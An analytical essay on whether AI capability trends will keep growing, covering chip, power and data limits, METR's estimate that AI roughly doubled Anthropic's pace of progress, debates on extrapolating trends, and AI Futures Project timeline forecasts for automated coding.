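The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the training compute of frontier models has grown about 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double every year. A run that used 5% of them would need all of them a little over four years later. Well before that, growth in training compute would have to slow to roughly the pace of chip supply, 0.4 OOMs a year. That is slower than the 0.7 OOMs of recent years but only a little below the 0.5 OOMs that Aschenbrenner assumed.

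More chips also need more electricity. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power would still require 1.8 times as much electricity each year, or ten times as much after four years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power and chip production were the tightest constraints on training, but would still allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Nesov's figure for the largest model of 2026 is 2.2 OOMs below that. Developers would close the gap in 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year, or around the end of 2030 if it grew by half an OOM a year.

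Text may run short sooner. Epoch AI also estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable text, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, developers need 2.2 times as much text each year and exhaust the supply around the start of 2028. This limit is easier to work around than the others, because developers can reuse text, have models write more of it, or rely on reinforcement learning, which requires tasks with checkable answers. Patel and Han's finding that better data reduced compute needs 12-fold also suggests that quality can partly substitute for quantity.

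Nobody publishes a good count of the researchers who work on making models more capable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) guesses that their number grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year and notes that companies can't produce new experts quickly. This limit would show up gradually, with no obvious starting year, as companies hired less experienced people or hired from one another, which doesn't enlarge the field.

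### Computation paid for with every task

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, has also argued that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. The extra computation has to be paid for again on every task, so this kind of progress ends when that computation costs more than the result is worth. If Ord is right, the trend should return to roughly its slower pre-2024 pace.

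Epoch AI's comparison of Claude models supports part of this, since about half of the gain from reasoning came from longer thinking. METR's chart doesn't show cost, so it can't settle the question. Suppose an agent now costs $1 for each hour of human work it replaces, and needs twice as much computation per human hour whenever task length doubles. If horizons grow tenfold a year and computation gets three times cheaper each year, the cost per human hour rises 3.3-fold a year. In just over three years it passes $50, the lowest hourly rate METR paid its testers. If the computation per human hour stays constant instead, agents become cheaper every year and Ord's limit never applies.

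The best recent evidence on cost is OpenAI's own chart of its researchers' spending on tokens. dprkay reads from it that daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, that would buy 75 to 150 hours of a skilled person's time. If running the models costs OpenAI only a tenth of the listed price, as dprkay supposes, the money would buy only 8 to 15 hours. Even then, three more doublings would bring the cost to $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million per researcher over a working year. dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the expense becomes untenable, and thinks that using tokens less wastefully might delay this by a few months.

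These figures describe the heaviest users, who may run many agents at once, so they don't show how much computation one long task uses. They do suggest that computation per researcher can't double every five weeks for much longer. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may also be too high to double again.

Even a temporary speedup would permanently move the forecast earlier. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would remain more than nine times as long as they would have been without the speedup. That lead equals nearly two years of growth at the slower pace.

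### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research is the force most likely to bend the trends upwards. METR tried to measure this effect from inside a leading company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

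METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's data included scores for models it had never released, which METR could date by when most employees got access. METR then compared the scores' growth since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
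| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate amounts to almost two years of past progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume, and METR found that most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

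METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public index points to a similar figure. Its leading score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 21 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier trend of 14. That estimate depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2, the latest model in the series.

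METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that figure when they shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the same share would imply 1.3.

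One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Because employees disagreed about how much AI contributed, METR's 80% is a judgement about disputed evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive.

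Two other disclosures affect how much to trust the result. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. Neither disclosure gives much reason to think METR's numbers are wrong, but outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

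Anthropic's statements show how much wording can matter. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

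### A jump in 2026, or reasoning training that came late

dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different lines through the same points. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, above its existing Opus models in 2026. dprkay found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the first Mythos model to use, raised the figure to 1.69.

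Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models' scores rule out a jump with no lasting change of pace, and dprkay agrees that the slope changed as well. The public models' scores alone would be consistent with only a jump. The new lines through the Mythos models still rise by 27 to 29 points a year, about as fast as METR's, so the two readings give almost the same forecast for the next few months. They differ on how much of the past year's gain came from moving to bigger models, a gain Anthropic couldn't repeat without paying for another increase in size.

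METR's finding about training compute is hard to reconcile with a jump. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the usual compute trend while the Opus models released around the same time were below that trend. His best guess is that progress at Anthropic sped up about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twofold. If so, a single straight line understates the current trend, and if the slope of the index kept rising, time horizons would grow superexponentially. He adds that the error bars are very large and the pattern may be noise.

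nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different objection, accepting that the slope changed but disputing the cause. A comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running page on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. Each company has sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later.

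This explains why the frontier as a whole hasn't sped up fourfold. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, but the reasons for that guess are redacted. Results from other companies would help identify the cause. OpenAI should speed up a second time as its agents improve if the cause is AI assistance, but not if Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning training.

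### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI has to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra explains this by separating training compute from algorithmic progress. Suppose each contributes half an OOM a year, as in Aschenbrenner's count. If compute grows no faster, algorithmic progress has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs a year, to raise the total from one OOM to two. If algorithms had instead contributed a full OOM and compute still half, algorithmic progress would have to grow 2.5-fold to double the total.

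Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Because it is uncertain how much algorithmic progress has to speed up, she gives a range of about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, and she settles on roughly ten times. She means that every researcher works ten times as fast, which is much more useful than having ten times as many employees.

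In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported about the same number, saying on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. Cotra's estimate is also sensitive to how much labour counts. For algorithmic progress to speed up 2.5-fold, labour would have to increase about 6-fold under her assumption of equal importance, 4-fold if labour counts for two-thirds and 16-fold if it counts for one-third, all before accounting for diminishing returns.

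A July 2026 calculation supports a much smaller minimum. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by about 20%. For overall progress to reach twice its old rate by October, researchers would have needed several times more help than Kwa's minimum.

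That is a reason to doubt METR's conclusion, though not a decisive one, because Kwa's figure is a lower limit for one kind of help and better models came out over the summer. Someone who finds a tenfold gain in researchers' output implausible should believe either that progress hasn't doubled or that something other than AI caused much of the doubling.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress, a different conclusion from the one METR published a month later. AI by then wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

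On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do a large share of this work without speeding up progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, growing help from AI may be keeping the trend line straight. Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, because a company can split the same improvement among more models.

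Circumstances may also have changed in the few weeks between the report and the interview. An executive's general remark is weaker evidence than a safety report that assesses the question directly, so for now Google's case is a reason not to apply Anthropic's rate to the whole field. Google may have used AI less effectively than Anthropic, or other causes may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

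### When the causes push in different directions

On these figures, text and money for training could become tight from about 2028, and chips and electricity between 2029 and 2031, so none of these has to stop the trends in 2027. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although METR's analysis of bottlenecks is also redacted. The causes of the trends therefore support premise 2 over the period that matters most to the best-known warnings, and they are stronger evidence for it than a good fit to past data. They also count against extending the same line well into the 2030s, which nobody could have inferred from the line's shape alone.

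Forecasts beyond 2028 depend on whether faster algorithmic progress could offset slower growth in spending. Training compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, about 0.54 from spending and 0.17 from cheaper computation. If spending growth falls from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the total drops to 0.35. To make up the difference, algorithmic progress would have to speed up about 1.7 times, from 0.5 to nearly 0.9 OOMs a year. On Cotra's assumptions that would take three times the labour, and more if experimental compute also grew more slowly or if the gains from algorithms depend on scale. The trend could stay straight through 2030, but only if AI's help with research increased about as fast as spending growth slowed.

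Knowing the cause of a trend adds more when the cause can be measured separately from the trend. Companies report their spending and chips can be counted, but researchers mostly infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Outsiders also can't measure AI's contribution at Anthropic separately while the direct evidence stays private, so the public case for a lasting acceleration rests mainly on the slope of AECI over a single year. Success rates by task length, or results from randomly assigning some projects to teams without the newest models, would give outsiders a measure of AI's help that doesn't depend on that slope.

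## Whether a straight line is a reason to expect more of the same

Some people cite the trend lines without discussing their causes. They argue that task length has doubled every few months for years, so it will keep doubling. Critics often answer that all exponential growth ends. Both sides rely on a general rule about trends, but we can't use either rule to predict when this trend will break.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

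The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past observations never single out one pattern to extend. Suppose an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first rule implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

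The same puzzle applies to the time horizon. "Task length doubles every four months" and "task length doubles every four months until the end of 2026, and every four years after that" fit the recent measurements equally well. The second rule looks contrived because it mentions a date, but Goodman replied that whether a rule has to mention a date depends on the vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to mention a date to define "green".

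AI forecasters can describe the same past progress in different terms. One may describe it as a steady gain per year, and another as a steady gain per tenfold increase in compute. The two descriptions match as long as compute grows at a steady rate. If companies start buying chips more slowly, the first forecaster expects progress to continue at the old pace and the second expects it to slow, although both are predicting more of the same.

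Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have already used in many successful predictions. His riddle applies just as much to a prediction that growth will stop, so it doesn't count against trend forecasts in particular. But it does mean that a forecaster needs a reason besides the straight line to extend this pattern, such as knowledge of what produces it or a record of how similar patterns have turned out.

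### A baby's weight and an epidemic's first weeks

A newborn weighing 3.5 kg doubles its weight in about five months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh about 14 tonnes on its fifth birthday. We would reject this forecast even if the baby's weights so far lay exactly on an exponential curve, because we have seen other children grow up and know roughly how large adults get.

Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million have a new infection, and that the number doubles every three days. This growth must end too, since the infection will eventually run out of people to infect. But growth may not slow noticeably until a tenth of the city, or 100,000 people, has caught the infection. That takes about ten doublings, so growth could stay close to exponential for a month. An official who waits 12 days to see whether the curve bends will face 16 times as many infections. Knowing that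 the growth must end is little help to the official, who needs to know how many people will fall ill before it does.

AI resembles the epidemic in that no earlier case shows where its growth will stop, and the limits that forecasters can estimate are still some way off. The comparison is weaker on harm, because every additional infection is bad in itself, whereas a longer time horizon is mostly useful unless it leads to something like the intelligence explosion in premise 3. The epidemic is a good argument for taking precautions before anyone is sure that growth will continue, if the burden of those precautions is small compared with the possible damage, but it is not evidence that growth will continue.

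### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published a series of conversations about how much anyone can learn from smooth trends. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has warned about superintelligence for decades. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. Both took the danger seriously, but Christiano expected trend lines to give a fair picture of how AI would develop, while Yudkowsky thought they would miss the events that mattered.

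In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can graph the first, but have no good graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. In his view, ignorance of any one of them is enough to make a predicted date unreliable.

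He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows what the minimum is now.

Yudkowsky's best historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They passed it in the early 2000s, but human-level AI didn't follow. Christiano, however, understood the book to forecast human-level AI for about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. The disagreement somewhat supports Yudkowsky's complaint, since two careful readers took different dates from the same book.

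Yudkowsky also doubts that forecasters can choose the right line. He writes that when people look back from 2040, "which trend the hindsighter will pick out is not predictable to us in advance." He recalls a 2007 contest to predict film ratings, in which the winning entry averaged the results of 107 separate models. A modern researcher would ask why the team hadn't trained one much larger model. At the time, there was no standard way to use far more computation to get better results, so nobody had much reason to treat the size of training runs as the trend to watch.

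Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, gave a reason for choosing compute in a comment on the essay. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. If progress depends on both, the input that has grown most probably explains most of the progress. Someone could have given this reason beforehand, although it leaves open how much compute a given ability requires.

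Christiano favored extrapolation because he thought it had generally worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting, and that stories about why this time would be different had done worse. He also expected AI progress to become smoother as the field grew, because a few people with a clever idea can transform a neglected field but make less difference in one that already has thousands of people and billions of dollars.

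The board game Go was their main test case. By Christiano's account, Go programs had improved since 1980 by about one stone (one move of handicap) a year. The first version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo to beat a professional was close to this trend, at four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier. Later versions gained about eight more stones, and Christiano accepted that this put them perhaps ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

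Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't remember anyone in the field predicting a year beforehand that Go professionals were about to lose. He suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit because they made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the suspicion about hindsight, but a ten-year jump is still a large exception to a smooth trend.

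Yudkowsky's strongest example is human evolution. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the Moon, and a graph of our ancestors' effect on the world would have shown almost no sign of this beforehand. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected somewhat weaker systems to have large visible effects first.

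A nuclear reactor is a clearer example of how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. If each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001 instead, the number rises by about the same factor. A plot of new neutrons per neutron would show only a small, steady increase from 0.999 to 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano replies that AI able to double its own ability in two years would come before AI that could do so in two hours, probably by years.

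Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the trend lines themselves than this might suggest. Yudkowsky said he was willing to bet against Christiano on narrow predictions, but not on whether a graph would stay on trend for three more years. He accepted much of premise 2 in the short run but disputed whether anyone could infer premise 3 from it.

Results since 2021 favor Christiano on what both he and Yudkowsky could measure. Capability scores and time horizons have risen fairly smoothly, though the rise steepened in 2024. Yudkowsky did better on the date in Cotra's report, the main target of his essay. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary of the debate, the report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052 and a 10% chance by 2031. Yudkowsky thought this was too late. Astral Codex Ten now agrees that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, but adds that the report's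 assumptions mostly held up better than its critics' objections.

The central disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is still open. Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth of about 5% a year until superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and world output hasn't come close to that yet.

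### Forecasting the costs of 53 technologies

Go and human evolution are single cases, and each side can pick cases that support its view. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested one simple method on many technologies. They collected cost records for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then forecast costs from various past dates, using only earlier data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Using six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

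Their method treats cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

where μ is the average yearly change. On an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the forecaster expects a return to the line. On a random walk, a bad year sets the technology back permanently, and later progress starts from the new level. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average past rate.

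For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate however well the forecaster knows the past. The second comes from having estimated the rate of progress from a limited record. The two are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than its record reaches back, the uncertain rate becomes the larger problem. Taking the square root gives the typical error, here as a multiple of one year's typical shock:

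| Years ahead | 3-year record | 7-year record | 33-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 14 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The actual errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the larger errors to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Progress was slightly slower than predicted over long periods, but they found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years.

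A typical shock to the cost of transistors was about half a year's average progress. If AI trends are as noisy, a three-year forecast from METR's faster trend, which has a record of about three years, would typically be wrong by more than a year and a half of progress, after allowing for the larger errors, and a seven-year forecast by more than three years. These figures are only a rough guide, because the time horizon isn't a cost and may behave differently. Errors of this size matter more for a forecast that names a particular year than for one that names a decade.

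Forecast errors also shrank as the researchers lengthened the record from 4 to 16 years, roughly as they should if rates of progress are stable. That is a reason to prefer METR's trend since 2019 to its faster trend since 2024, even though the faster trend has predicted better so far.

Solar power shows that extrapolation can reveal that experts are too cautious and still get the date wrong. In 2014, solar supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy and had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades. Farmer and Lafond calculated that it would supply 20% by 2027 if the trends continued. The International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario had solar panels producing 16% of electricity in 2050, which is a smaller amount because electricity is only part of energy use. Solar has since grown much faster than the agency assumed, but with 2027 a few weeks away, it still supplies far less than 20% of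 the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to drift away from an exponential.

Wright's law forecasts cost from a cause of progress, the total number of units ever produced, instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study by Lafond and colleagues, compared it with forecasts based on time and found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both rules fit the same data when production grows at a steady rate. If cost falls by 20% whenever total production doubles, and production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year. If production later doubles only every four years, the rule based on production predicts a fall of about 5% a year, while the rule based on time still predicts 11%. Past data can't show which rule is right until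 production growth changes, but a forecaster worried about a slowdown in AI spending needs to know.

### Famous lines and planned ones

Technologies usually become famous for steady progress after they have made it. Moore's law is the standard example of a reliable trend because it held for decades, and few people remember trends that broke after five years. Farmer and Lafond's sample has a milder form of this selection problem. They used the records that were available and dropped 13 products that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records wouldn't have known which products to drop.

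Selection weakens the evidence from a long record but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose half of all trends are sturdy, with a 5% chance of breaking each year, and half are fragile, with a 35% chance. A new trend chosen at random has a 57% chance of lasting three years. Most fragile trends break within seven years, so about 93% of the trends that survive that long are sturdy, and a survivor has an 82% chance of lasting three more. If all trends had the same chance of breaking each year, surviving seven years would not raise a trend's chance of lasting three more.

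The best way to guard against selection bias is to count only results that came after someone published the trend. METR described its trend in March 2025, and time horizons have since grown at least as fast as predicted. Those results can't have influenced METR's choice of what to plot, although METR has changed the tasks since then. But the new results cover less than two years. OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times as much training compute for each generation was just as familiar until GPT-5 broke it, and forecasters now cite it much less.

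A trend can also last because people plan around it. Chip companies treated Moore's law as a timetable, since each expected its competitors to keep up. AI companies likewise order chips and build data centres because they expect larger budgets to bring better models. This is a reason to expect the spending trend to continue while companies can afford it. It also makes the trend vulnerable, because if investors stopped believing in it, they would stop funding it.

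Companies can plan inputs more reliably than results. A company can decide to buy ten times as many chips, but it can't guarantee that they will produce an AI researcher. Still, people who want a result will look for other ways to get it, and Yudkowsky compares forecasters who ignore this to people watching a lump of ice drift through space. Researchers look for cheaper methods, as they did when they turned to reasoning training, so a trend in ability can outlast the trend in the input that first produced it.

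### Predicting that a trend will stop

Someone who expects a trend to end before AI becomes dangerous is also making a forecast, and needs a reason and at least a rough date. All exponential growth ends, but that is as consistent with an end in 2027 as with one in 2045. With a baby's growth, we can explain why it slows and give an approximate adult weight.

Yudkowsky made a proper forecast of this kind in 2021, naming a mechanism and a level, so we can judge roughly how wrong he was. He suspected that if developers kept enlarging the GPT design without changing it, its abilities would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be like. The closest test was GPT-4.5, whose benchmark gains roughly matched the earlier trend. That counts against him, although a defender could say that GPT-4.5 wasn't exactly the old design and that later progress relied heavily on new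 kinds of training.

General uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive should make a forecaster give more weight to early dates as well as late ones, and only evidence about AI can justify moving the central date. In the essay, an invented critic tells Yudkowsky that anyone unsure of his own forecast should spread his probabilities more widely and so move the central date later. Yudkowsky responds with the example of someone who puts the central date 50,000 years in the future, who would probably be about 99% sure that human-level AI won't arrive within 1,000 years. That is an extremely confident claim.

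How much each side has to prove depends on what it claims. A forecaster who names 2028 has to defend both the trend and the threshold. A critic who says only that 2028 is unproven has much less to defend, but that claim doesn't justify planning as though nothing will happen before 2040. The argument that AI companies will run short of money around 2028 does give a cause and a date for a slowdown, but it still leaves one or two more years of growth at roughly the present rate.

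## From a projected value to a date, and how past dates have fared

To get a date from a trend line, a forecaster has to choose an event, such as AI becoming able to take over research, decide what value on the graph corresponds to it, and find where the line crosses that value. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start" in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. The group has published and revised the rest of its calculation several times since April 2025, so we can see how much of each date came from the line and how much from the other choices.

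### Choosing the event and the value

*AI 2027* relied on a demanding coding milestone, the superhuman coder. As Lifland and Jurkovic defined it, a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it had research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) instead uses the Automated Coder (AC), a milestone a company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

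The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), also needs research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. A SAR has the taste of the best human researcher, so a company no longer needs human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds events that aren't abilities, such as AI's first large effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters who name different years may be predicting different events.

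Choosing the value is harder. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. Both were very unsure of their own numbers. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's from 16 hours to two working years. Part of the difficulty is that the estimate depends on which tasks are used and how people are timed. Lifland's estimate was six months for real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives, but it became ten years when he converted it to METR's tasks and METR's way of timing people.

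### How far the threshold moves the date

Only the threshold varies in the table below. The projections start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, and assume a constant doubling time and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Who suggested it | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Jurkovic, April 2025 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
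| 1 year | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | September 2029 | May 2032 |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, until April 2026 | March 2030 | April 2033 |
| 10 years | Lifland, April 2025 | October 2030 | April 2034 |
| 100 years | Kokotajlo, as an extreme case | November 2031 | March 2036 |

The last row comes from a question Kokotajlo asked in December 2025: "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" The dates in the top and bottom rows differ by a little over three years at the faster pace and by more than five and a half at the slower one. Unlike these dates, the group's own forecasts allow for doubling times that get shorter and for AI's help with research. Both assumptions bring the dates forward and closer together.

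Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, which moves the date in the table about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the cut to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. At the same time, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which moves the date 16 months earlier with a one-year threshold. In the group's full model, his median date for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

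Opus 4.6 therefore shortened Kokotajlo's forecast both by scoring higher on METR's chart and by leading him to lower the threshold. This isn't double counting if he lowered the threshold because of something METR doesn't measure, such as how useful engineers find the model. But the threshold depends partly on his impression of current models, and it could rise again if a later release disappoints him.

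### Changes to the model and changes in the evidence

Before those cuts, the group had moved its dates later. With Lifland's central estimates, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming that doubling times got shorter. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031.

In that model, getting from the required horizon to a date now takes two steps. The group first estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to reach the horizon. It then simulates how quickly effective compute grows as the company adds chips and staff and as AI takes over more of the research.

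About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Updated estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and counting the compute used for experiments added about a year each. Only 0.6 years came from horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. Most of the five-year slip in the headline date therefore came from the forecasters correcting their own assumptions rather than from disappointing AI progress.

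### From horizons to uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the group didn't know which time horizon corresponded to the AC milestone, or whether any finite one did (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A company might keep its engineers because it can't trust an AI's judgement, no matter how long the tasks the AI can finish. Halstead thinks poor judgement and poor alignment could plausibly be what delays an AC.

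Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

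| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the group's full model, and using it delays the date by only about four months. The estimate of present uplift matters much more. METR's follow-up trial with developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Changing the estimate from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years.

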